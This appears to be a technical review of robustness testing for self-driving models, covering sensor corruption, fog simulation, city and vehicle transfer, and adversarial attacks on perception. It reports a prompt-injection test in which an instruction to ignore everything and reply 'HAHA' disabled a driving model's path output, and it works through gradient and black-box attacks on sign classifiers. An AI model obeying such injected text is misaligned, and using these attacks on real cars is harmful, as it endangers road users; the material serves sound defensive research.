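Expected calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its share of correct answers, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. Under glare, Qwen's accuracy fell by 12.6 points and its calibration error rose by 13.9. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and about 93% under glare, even though it made many more mistakes under glare.

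A planner might still use the models' confidence if it were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. To test this, the researchers computed an uncertainty score for each answer and measured how often a correct answer scored as less uncertain than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Glare reduced this rate from 67% to 60% for Qwen and from 62% to 55% for DriveFusionQA, even though DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose.

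Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. On STRIDE-QA Bench, even the best model answered only 18% of the clean questions correctly, and corruption changed scores by −2.6 to +3.6 points. On Open Spatial Reasoning, Qwen answered four more questions correctly under glare, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also tried a correction called Visual Evidence Augmentation, which needs no retraining. It uses the model's attention weights to find and emphasise the parts of the image that matter for the answer. Excluding the 50-question benchmark, it raised accuracy in 40 of 60 combinations of model, benchmark and corruption. Alpamayo gained 6.7 to 7.8 points on corrupted DrivingVQA images, but it also gained 7.4 on clean ones, so the correction improved its answers in general without reducing the effect of corruption. Alpamayo's confidence measures got worse, and it lost accuracy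 on every version of STRIDE-QA Bench. The correction usually took less than a second but took up to three seconds for one model, which is too slow for a moving car.

None of these tests required a model to drive. A wrong count of parked cars may not affect the planner, and a model that answers a theory question correctly might still fail to brake.

### Planning a path from corrupted data

Liao and colleagues tested planning directly, though only in open loop. In their benchmark, RoboDriveBench, a model plans the car's path over the next three seconds from corrupted recordings in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The corruptions simulate darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three levels of severity. Five more alter the text instructions that a vision-language model receives.

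RoboDriveVLM turns lidar and radar data into pictures of the scene from above. In the lidar picture, colour channels show the height of each point, and in the radar picture, lines show how fast objects are moving. A vision-language model takes these pictures and the camera images as input and writes out the path as text. A second version adapts itself on 32 samples before the test. It plans one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from all the sensors together, then trains itself towards the path to which it assigns the highest probability.

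The table compares clean data with the average over the six sensor corruptions. UniAD and VAD are end-to-end models without language. Liao and colleagues rebuilt the next two designs themselves, so the original systems might score differently.

| Model | Path error, clean | Path error, corrupted | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.94 m | 0.13% | 0.65% |
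| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.86 m | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.56 m | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.14% | 0.15% |

Lidar and radar clearly helped RoboDriveVLM. The adapted version's better collision results are harder to interpret, because the 32 samples used to adapt it came from the test data and already contained the corruption. On the road, the model would have to adapt to a fault that was not in its earlier data.

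OpenEMMA had by far the most collisions on clean data, which kept its ratio of corrupted to clean collisions just below 1. It seems the most robust by that ratio alone, so the ratio is useful only alongside the collision figures.

Liao and colleagues also multiply each ratio by 1 plus the share of frames in which the model produced no valid path, but this penalty is too weak. When they inserted an instruction to ignore everything else and reply "HAHA", RoboDriveVLM gave no valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 frames. Its penalised ratio was still 101%, almost the same as on clean data, because the remaining frames happened to contain few collisions. The adapted version failed to give a valid path in only 32 frames. Deleting words from the instructions reduced the accuracy of the paths themselves more than the "HAHA" instruction did. It raised RoboDriveVLM's average error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres;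 with adaptation, the error was 0.67 metres.

### How closely artificial fog matches real fog

The first benchmarks for these conditions used photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) added synthetic corruptions to three image sets, including street scenes, and *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) did the same with lidar data. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used eight kinds of lidar corruption at three severities. Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 3D object detectors against 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data. The main objection to this work is that artificial fog may not affect a model the way real fog does.

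According to the 2019 benchmark, models that did better on its synthetic corruptions also did better in real rain, snow and fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this claim with models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with scores on ACDC, a set of photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. Average scores on the two had a correlation of 0.76. Scores on synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow well (0.87), but synthetic fog predicted real fog poorly (0.35), and changes in brightness predicted night poorly (0.27). Synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted scores in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did.

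The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models. That conclusion seems too strong for fog and darkness. Even a high correlation shows only that the models that do well on synthetic corruptions also tend to do well in real conditions. A model can keep its rank while missing far more signs in real snow than in artificial snow.

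The fog in that comparison was a simple image effect. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tested a physical simulation instead. They estimated the distance of every pixel in 270,000 images from Waymo's recordings and added physically modelled fog. They then trained detectors on the foggy images and tested them on real fog. The training did not help, which suggests that the simulation missed what makes real fog difficult. Detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.063 when trained with fog of one density and 0.059 with mixed densities, compared with 0.065 for a detector trained only on clear weather.

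Training on simulated fog appears much more effective when the test fog is simulated too. In the densest fog tested by Panwar and colleagues, it raised a camera detector's mean average precision from 0.272 to 0.647, close to the 0.692 that a clear-weather detector reached on clear images. The gap between the two studies suggests that detectors can learn patterns specific to a simulator, but it doesn't prove this, because the real fog images came from another region and other cameras. The scores on real fog, around 0.06, are so low that the change of place may have mattered more than the fog.

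Simulated fog that looks more convincing isn't necessarily more useful for training. Mohamed and Huang asked 22 people to compare their fog with an older simulation, and the participants preferred the new fog in 93% of judgements. But when the researchers pretrained a detector on each kind of fog before training it further on real fog, they found no clear difference in the results.

Driving models can be tested on real recordings of bad weather, but there are few of them. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). The DENSE recordings cover more than 10,000 kilometres of northern Europe, but *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used only 442 of their fog samples for its test. Such recordings also don't usually include the same scene in clear air, so a tester can't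 easily tell how much of a low score is due to the fog. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), which simulates weather in lidar data, calls for scans of the same objects in the same positions in both real rain and clear weather.

Weather chambers can provide matching scans of the same scene in different weather. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded a target car with camera, lidar and radar under adjustable rain and fog, by day and by night. But chambers are short and their drops are artificial. According to *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), one earlier fog model was designed only to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 metres long, which is shorter than the distance at which a car should detect a stop sign. A tester could get closer to real conditions by parking an instrumented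 car at a junction and recording while fog arrives and clears, although the traffic would change during the recording.

Synthetic corruption is most useful for choosing which real conditions to test, but the miss rates it produces are not estimates of miss rates on the road. If a detector starts missing signs in simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility, engineers have reason to collect real data in fog of similar density.

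### When the camera and the lidar fail together

Suppose fog accounts for 5% of driving, and the camera and the lidar each miss 60% of cyclists in fog and 2% at other times. Each sensor then misses 4.9% overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same cyclist 0.24% of the time (4.9% of 4.9%). But if they are independent only within fog, both miss 36% of the cyclists there (60% of 60%), which alone gives a joint rate of 1.8%, more than seven times as high. The joint rate is probably higher still, because both sensors do worst where the fog is thickest and the cyclist furthest away.

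Fog affects both cameras and lidar because its droplets scatter the light they depend on. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) found serious problems in all four lidars tested in a fog chamber. They point out that manufacturers can't simply make the beam brighter, because eye-safety rules limit the laser's power. In the densest fog in FogDrive, the lidar recorded almost nothing beyond 36 metres, and the droplets reflected enough light to create false points near the car.

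Panwar and colleagues did not count how often both sensors missed the same vehicle, but their results fit this account. A detector that combined camera and lidar and was trained on all three fogs scored 0.768 in light fog and 0.655 in dense fog. Radar waves are far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so the simulation left the radar data unchanged. Adding radar raised the dense-fog score by less than 0.01. That gain probably understates what radar can do, because the simulated unit faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles. However, the version with radar also received more training, which may explain some of the gain.

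Problems other than weather can also affect several sensors at once. For example, spray from a lorry can cover them, and a timing fault can make camera and lidar data show a moving cyclist in different places. Possenti and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks rarely covered such combinations.

A fused model can also fail when only one sensor is bad. Darkness doesn't affect lidar, so Liao and colleagues left the lidar data unchanged in their dark scenes. Yet in the darkest ones, RoboDriveVLM's path error rose from 0.39 to 0.91 metres, much more than in any other weather or lighting condition. The model evidently didn't rely enough on the good lidar data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) gives a closed-loop example of the possible consequence. In simulated low light, a camera-lidar model labelled the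 gravel beside the road as drivable and left the road at a bend.

To test how a driving model handles sensor faults, testers can repeat a drive with each sensor switched off, then with each pair switched off. They should also try a sensor that keeps sending its last good frame. A blank image is easy to recognise as a fault, but a frozen picture of an empty junction looks normal, and the car may drive on while a cyclist enters the road.

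## Testing in new cities and countries and on new vehicles

A car with clean sensors in clear weather can still fail because its developers never recorded data anywhere like the place it is driving. Most developers train a model in a few cities and hope to sell it in many more, often on several vehicles. They therefore need to measure how much worse it drives in new cities, in new countries and on new vehicles.

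### What changes from place to place

A move from one country to another changes several things at once, and each can cause a different failure:

| What changes | Example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Brick terraces in Boston, tropical trees in Singapore | The detector misses a cyclist against an unfamiliar background |
| Signs | Japan's triangular stop sign | The detector misses or misreads the sign |
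| Road layout | Roundabouts, hotel drop-off zones | The planned path leaves the road |
| Side of the road | Right in Boston, left in Singapore | The car drifts towards oncoming traffic |
| Traffic rules | Turning on a red light | The car makes an illegal turn |
| Object sizes | Japan's kei cars, at most 1.48 metres wide | The car misjudges distance |
| Local behaviour | How small a gap drivers accept when merging | The car cuts in, or waits for a gap that never comes |

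Object sizes matter because a camera model can use an object's apparent width to judge its distance. Suppose a model has learned that cars are about 1.9 metres wide. A kei car 20 metres ahead looks as narrow as a 1.9-metre-wide car at 26 metres, so the model may brake too late.

Traffic rules pose a different problem because the picture may not show them. A red light looks much the same in Boston and London, but a driver in Boston may turn right on red after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, while no driver in London may turn on red. Training on pictures from both cities doesn't resolve the conflict unless the model also has information about which country it is in.

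A new place can also change how often the car encounters things it can already recognize. In City AM's *Wayve*, the British self-driving company Wayve said London has ten times as many pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users as San Francisco. If so, a detector that misses the same share of cyclists in both cities would miss far more of them in London.

Testers can isolate some of these changes. Mirroring a Boston recording puts the traffic on the left and changes nothing else except the lettering, which is reversed. Most published tests move the model to another city and measure the combined effect of all the changes.

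### Keeping the test streets out of the training data

Testing a model in a new place requires a test set from streets that aren't in its training data. Many standard datasets don't provide one. Their makers put each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, but different drives often follow the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that in nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

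Geographic overlap between training and test data matters most for models that map the road around the car. Such a model can recognise a junction from its buildings and recall the layout, instead of working it out from the images. Some mapping models lost more than 45 points of mAP when the training and test data were geographically separate.

To build a separate test set, a tester cuts the map into regions and assigns each region to training, validation or testing. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* uses shares of 70%, 15% and 15%, and draws the regions so that each set has a similar mix of neighbourhoods, weather, times of day and road objects. The tester then measures the distance from every test sample to the nearest training sample. Dividing nuScenes this way reduced the share of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample to 1.1%. These samples were all near the borders between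 regions, and a tester can delete them.

Such a test set measures how well the model drives on new streets in a familiar city. To measure how well it drives in a new city, testers have to hold out whole cities. The results then depend heavily on which city is held out, so the study recommends repeating the test with different cities and averaging the scores. Testers should also report the lowest score.

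Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same overlap in the NAVSIM benchmark. In its original division, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers made a separate division with an overlap of 0.2% and trained four models on each version. They then compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. Scores are out of 100:

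| Model | Trained on original division | Trained on separate division | Change on the same scenes | Change when each version uses its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 | −0.3 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 | +2.3 |

The last column shows that scoring each version on its own test set hides most of the loss, because the two sets differ in difficulty.

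Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the two training sets differ in other ways. The other models' larger losses seem to come from having memorised places. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The version trained on the original division also drew roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as visible ones, with an IoU of 0.654 against 0.659. For the version trained on the separate division, the figures were 0.480 and 0.538.

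The 6-point loss came mostly from plans that failed completely. The share of DiffusionDrive's plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, and the most common reason was that the path left the road.

Poh and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score. Some of the scenes in that test were computer reconstructions seen from off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The two experiments used different models and scenes, so it is still unclear whether memory helps a model once it leaves the recorded path.

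A driving model that memorizes streets can still suit some services. A driverless taxi that serves one mapped district returns to the same junctions every day, so a test on those junctions is fair for that service. But the company can't use the score to predict how the taxi will do in a new city.

### From Singapore to Boston

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CityTransfer-Bench, which tests models on a city left out of their training. Models train on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and are tested on the Boston scenes. The benchmark covers three tasks, each with its own model: detecting objects, labelling the ground around the car as seen from above (map segmentation), and planning a path. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on both cities.

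| Training data | Detection mAP | Map segmentation IoU | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |
| Singapore only | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore, with CityGen images | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Singapore, with CityGen images in Singapore's style | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 m | 0.436% |
| Half of Singapore, with CityGen images | 12.49 | 48.78 | 1.116 m | 0.333% |
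| A fifth of Singapore, with CityGen images | 11.18 | 47.88 | 1.147 m | 0.367% |

Training on Singapore alone lowered the detector's score by 38% and the segmentation model's by 43%. The change of city may not explain all of this loss, because the Singapore models also had less than half the training data (12,435 of 28,130 samples). A fairer comparison would be with models trained on 12,435 samples drawn from both cities.

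The models trained on both cities may have had another advantage, because their training data included Boston, probably with many of the test streets. Qian and colleagues say they trained these models on the full dataset and tested them on all the Boston scenes, so it is unclear whether some test scenes were also in the training data.

Using a fifth of the Singapore data instead of all of it (last row of the table) lowered the segmentation score by only 3 points, compared with the 33-point gap between the first two rows, so the amount of data probably explains little of that gap. It may explain more of the detection gap, which is about 6 points, because the same cut lowered the detection score by 1.9 points. The estimate is rough because the synthetic images may have made up for some of the missing data.

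CityGen, the researchers' method for reducing the gap, generates images of Singapore's streets that look like Boston's. It projects the lane lines and the boxes around road users from a labelled Singapore scene into each camera view. A vision-language model describes unlabelled video from Boston, and an image generator produces images that match both the projected geometry and the description. The road users stay where they were, so the Singapore labels still apply. The driving models train on these images first, then on the real Singapore data.

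The synthetic images recovered 46% of the loss in detection and 23% of the loss in segmentation. Just over a third of each gain remained when the descriptions came from Singapore instead of Boston, so some of the benefit came from extra training on varied images, whatever city they resembled. CityGen changes a street's appearance but keeps its layout, including traffic on the left. That may be why it helped detection more than segmentation, which depends on the shape of the road.

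The collision rates are harder to believe. With CityGen, the Singapore planner had fewer collisions than the planner trained on both cities, and even fewer when trained on half the real data. Removing real training data is unlikely to improve a planner, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference between these rates, and perhaps for some of the rise from 0.373% to 0.442%. All of these rates also come from an open-loop test.

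### Driving on a new map without cameras

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios, then tested it in closed loop in a simulated Singapore. Each nine-second run counted as a success if the car reached its goal.

The planner succeeded in 42% of the runs. It left the road in 36%, collided in 4% (sometimes before or after leaving the road), and ran out of time in 21%. In the reverse test, from Singapore to Boston, the success rate was 37%. In one of those runs, a car that had learned to keep left drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

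The researchers then adapted the planner with a method called NOMAD, which needs Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density but no recordings of Singapore drivers. The method places cars on the map and gives each a goal. Copies of the planner drive all the cars and learn by trial and error, which is known as self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training also penalises the planner for moving away from actions to which the Boston version gave a high probability, so that it doesn't reach its goals by driving in ways people wouldn't.

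After a billion simulated steps, which took 72 hours of GPU time, the planner's success rate rose to between 87 and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers chose. In the adapted planner's failure breakdown, off-road runs fell to 0.9%.

The change of city explains only part of the original failure rate. A planner that imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios succeeded in just 55% of runs there, about 13 points more than the planner trained in Boston. Most of NOMAD's gain therefore came from fixing weaknesses that the planner would have had in any city. The local map still made a clear difference, as the planner improved much less in Singapore when the researchers ran the self-play on Boston's map instead.

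NOMAD doesn't test vision, because the planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, along with the lanes and road edges, as exact numbers. Unfamiliar signs and unusually narrow cars therefore can't cause recognition errors. The main results also provide little evidence about local behaviour, since copies of the same planner drove all the moving vehicles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture, and that gaps in the map, such as missing roadside parking, leave the planner poorly prepared. A developer could use NOMAD to prepare the planning side of a modular system for a new city, but would have to test perception there separately.

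### Adapting a model that uses cameras

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts end-to-end models, which plan directly from camera images. It adds a store of learned reference situations, each linked to a path that a human driver took. For a new scene, it combines these paths according to how closely each reference resembles the model's internal description of the scene. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that also estimates the uncertainty of the result, which is larger when no reference is a close match.

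During training, the base model learns to agree with these combined paths as well as with the human driver. In a new city, it can keep learning from them even when nobody has recorded the correct path. The table gives results for two models that moved from Boston to Singapore:

| Training | VAD path error | VAD collision rate | SparseDrive path error | SparseDrive collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
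| Boston only | 1.245 m | 0.430% | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.178 m | 0.211% | 0.791 m | 0.154% |
| Ordinary retraining with Singapore paths | 1.193 m | 0.263% | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| RoCA with Singapore images only | 1.025 m | 0.192% | 0.711 m | 0.132% |
| RoCA with Singapore paths | 0.946 m | 0.178% | 0.492 m | 0.096% |

RoCA helped both models before they were trained on any data from Singapore. Its version without recorded paths is less convincing because it beat ordinary retraining only for VAD. For SparseDrive, the better of the two models, ordinary retraining did better on both measures, so recorded paths from the new city seem worth collecting.

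A developer may not need many samples from the new city. After retraining on 5% of the Singapore data, SparseDrive with RoCA had a path error of 0.707 metres when the samples were random and 0.673 metres when they were the ones with the highest uncertainty under RoCA.

The results after adaptation are probably too optimistic for new streets. Yasarla and colleagues appear to have used nuScenes' usual training and validation sets, whose locations overlap heavily, so a model adapted on the Singapore training drives may be tested at the same junctions. The overlap doesn't affect the first two rows, where the models had no Singapore data. All the results also come from open-loop tests.

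### What Wayve has reported

Wayve has tested its end-to-end model in far more places than any of these studies. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) describes driving one model in 90 cities in 90 days, without detailed stored maps or retraining for any region. The drives took more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of them in dense urban areas. By February 2026, Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan (Wayve, 2026).

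Wayve calls these drives zero-shot, meaning that it didn't tune the model for a city before driving there. The training data could still include recordings from that city. Wayve lists 219 cities with no earlier local data, 260 with less than 10 kilometres and 81 with less than 100 kilometres. The 219 cities are the most informative for testing the model in unfamiliar cities.

The text of the two announcements describes where and for how long the cars drove, but not how often the supervisor had to take over, how often the cars crashed, or how Wayve chose the routes. The drives are good evidence that the model can operate in many cities with a person ready to intervene, but a reader can't use them to estimate how often it would fail without one, or how much worse it drives in a new city than in London.

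Wayve has published its improvement figures as multiples of an unstated starting point. Its British model at first did worse in the United States than at home. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of US data, and another 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". The article doesn't define the measure or make clear whether the fortyfold gain includes the earlier fivefold one. If the measure were distance between interventions, a fivefold gain could mean going from 1 kilometre to 5 or from 100 to 500.

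Accounts of the result also differ. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reported that the model was approaching its UK performance after the 500 hours, which Wayve collected over eight weeks. According to a caption in EV Magazine, credited to Wayve, it reached parity. The 500 hours added to what the model had already learned in the UK, so they don't show how much data a new developer would need.

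The model performed three times better on its first drives in Germany than on its first drives in the United States. Wayve attributes the improvement to more varied training data. But Germany was probably also an easier move, because the model had already learned to drive on the right in the United States. For Japan, UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) relays that the model doubled its score on an internal measure within a month.

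Outside readers could judge the claims if Wayve published the takeovers per 1,000 kilometres and the amount of local training data for each city, with London as a baseline.

### Regions missing from the tests

The public recordings in these studies come from a small part of the world. nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, NAVSIM adds Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, and Argoverse 2, which includes some of the same streets, covers six American cities. Singapore is the only place among them outside North America, Europe and East Asia, and because it is wealthy and has well-kept roads, it poorly represents cities like Lagos, Karachi or La Paz.

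Wayve's reported drives were all in Europe, North America and Japan. The company says its training data come from more than 70 countries, which probably include some outside those regions. Those data may help the model drive there, but the drives don't show whether they do.

Results from Boston may be a poor guide to how a driving model will perform in a city where motorcycles fill the gaps between cars, lane markings have worn away and animals walk on the road. A detector with no category for an autorickshaw might miss it, or label it a car and get its size wrong. Drivers may get through a junction by edging forward, which a planner trained on American traffic could treat as an imminent collision. Without local recordings, a developer can only guess which of these would cause the most problems.

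More data from the same cities won't show how well a model handles new ones. Nearly 16,000 of the nuScenes training samples come from Boston, but together they are only one example of a city. Training a model in Boston and testing it in Singapore, then doing the reverse, measures transfer between only two cities, which is a weak basis for predicting performance in a third.

### Moving the model to another vehicle

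A model can also fail in a familiar city when it is used in an unfamiliar vehicle, for example because the camera is at a different height. On a flat road, the further away an object is, the closer its base appears to the horizon. From a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, the base of an object 15 metres away appears at the same angle as the base of an object 20 metres away does from a camera 2 metres up. If a model learned to judge distance in a van with the higher camera and was then used in a car with the lower one, it could estimate that a cyclist 15 metres away was 20 metres away.

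Small changes in camera angle also matter. From a height of 1.5 metres, the base of an object 30 metres away lies 2.9 degrees below the horizon. If the new mounting tilts the camera down by an uncorrected 1 degree, the object appears only 1.9 degrees below the expected horizon, as if it were 46 metres away. Developers can reduce such errors by giving the model each camera's measured position and angle. Other clues, such as an object's size, may also help the model judge distance. Testers can check how sensitive the model is to these changes by shifting the camera in small steps in a simulator and recording when the model's plan changes.

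A new sensor set changes the input more fundamentally. A lidar with 32 beams typically returns far fewer points from a distant cyclist than one with 128, and a model trained on the denser data may fail to detect the cyclist from so few points. Some vehicles have no lidar at all. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* notes that Argoverse 2 and nuScenes have similar sensors in a slightly different arrangement, so moving a model from one dataset to the other changes both the cities and the sensor layout.

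Whether a path is safe depends partly on the vehicle. When the front wheels follow a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the rear wheels cut inside it. They cut in by 0.37 metres on a car with 2.7 metres between the axles, and by 0.67 metres on a van with 3.6 metres between them. A path that just clears the kerb in the car would put the van's rear wheel on the pavement. A heavily loaded vehicle may also need more room to stop.

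The published evidence from Wayve and Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, is again company claims. James reports that Wayve's model improved eightfold on a new vehicle after 100 hours of data from it, but doesn't name the measure. Waabi (2026) moved software trained on a Peterbilt 579 truck to a Volvo with different sensors and controls. The company says the Volvo drove on highways and city streets with no new training data and needed no human intervention from the first mile. Its announcement doesn't give the distance driven or the test conditions. Both vehicles are heavy American road tractors, so the change was smaller than a move from a car to a truck would be.

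To compare two sensor sets fairly, testers can mount both on one vehicle and record the same traffic simultaneously. To separate the effects of vehicle and place, they need four tests, with the old and new vehicles each driven in both the old and new cities. Suppose a detector misses 2% of cyclists with the original vehicle and city, 4% when only the vehicle changes and 5% when only the city changes. If the two increases added together, it would miss 7% when both change. The actual rate could be much higher if, for example, the new vehicle's camera has a poorer view of the side of the road where cyclists ride in the new country. A company that enters a new country with a new vehicle therefore has to test the two together.

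## Searching for inputs that fool the perception system

An attacker can respond to any defence, so engineers test a model against adversarial inputs by searching, as an attacker would, for changes that make perception fail. These searches test only the perception system, so engineers need a separate test to find out whether the failures make the car drive wrongly.

### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

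An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

An attacker with white-box access has a full copy of the model and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the results, which may include a confidence for every class or just the top label. An attacker with no access can develop the images on a similar model.

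In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image itself, which on the road would mean breaking into the car's computer. A physical attack changes an object in the scene or sends a false signal to a sensor. The attacker may want to hide an object, make the system detect one that isn't there, or change an object's label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

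In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shone patterned infrared light on traffic signs. People cannot see the pattern, but many camera sensors record it. The researchers assume that the attacker can read the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights, that the car's camera has no infrared filter, and that the car relies on cameras alone. They say many carmakers omit the filter because it makes cameras worse in low light, but the results are of very little use to a carmaker that fits one.

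### Following the gradient

With white-box access, the attacker can use the same mathematics that trains a model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss *L*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label *y* a low confidence. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image *x* to increase the loss. According to Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient method, which in its usual form takes one step:

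*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. *ε* is the largest change the tester allows to any pixel.

Suppose a toy classifier has three inputs between 0 and 1. It computes a score *z* = 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 3.6, and its confidence in "stop sign" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%, so the classifier correctly reports a stop sign. The loss is −ln *p*, and its gradient is (*p* − 1) times the weights, or (−1.51, 0.76, −1.13). Adding *ε* = 0.1 times the signs of the gradient, (−1, +1, −1), gives the new image (0.7, 0.4, 0.4). The score falls to −0.4 and the confidence to 40%, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

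The change looks large because the toy image has only three inputs. Changing each input lowers the score a little, and the effects add up. A colour image of just 5 by 5 pixels has 75 inputs. If their weights had the same average size, changing each input by 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, would lower the score by the same amount.

One step is the best possible attack on the toy classifier because its score is a straight-line function of the inputs. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step may miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient each time:

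*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the nearest permitted value. With *α* = 0.04 in the toy example, the first input goes from 0.8 to 0.76, 0.72 and then 0.68. That is more than 0.1 from 0.8, so the projection sets it to 0.7. For a targeted attack, the tester instead changes the image to reduce the loss for the desired wrong label. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck.

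### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker who can read confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. This takes four queries on the toy classifier, but it would take far more for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values.

Random search usually needs far fewer queries. Zimmer and colleagues start with a random arrangement of small squares on the sign. In each round, their program replaces some of the squares, queries the classifier, and keeps the new arrangement only if it narrows the gap between the confidence in the correct label and the highest confidence in any other. It replaces half the squares at first and fewer later. The search succeeds when the classifier is more confident in a wrong label than in the correct one. In a simulation of signs in near-darkness, it fooled a classifier in 90.6% of attempts, after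 an average of 123 queries. Randomly placed squares, with no search, fooled it in 45.4%.

The researchers suggest that a car's owner could look at the dashboard to see how the car reads a sign. But this search needs confidence scores, and a dashboard that shows only the recognised sign does not provide them.

An attacker who cannot query the car's model can train a substitute, use full access to it to find inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the car's model. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features. An attacker who can make some queries can label the substitute's training images with the target's outputs, which makes the two models more alike. Zimmer and colleagues made patterns to fool each of four classifiers. The patterns fooled the classifier they were made for in 95 to 98% of attempts and the other three in 56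 to 77%. A test that uses only a substitute can therefore make the target look safer than it is.

### From the image file to the street

A perturbation that works in an image file often fails once it is printed. Printers and cameras shift colours, and the camera's exposure changes with the light. Distance removes fine detail. If a sign 60 centimetres wide appears 20 pixels wide from 30 metres away, each pixel averages an area 3 centimetres across, so any finer pattern blurs into a single colour. The sign also appears at a different angle in each frame as the car approaches.

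Expectation over transformation is a way to search for a pattern that survives these changes. The tester defines a set Ω of transformations *T*, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and looks for the perturbation *δ* that makes the average loss as large as possible:

max over *δ* of E_{*T*∼Ω}[*L*(*T*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

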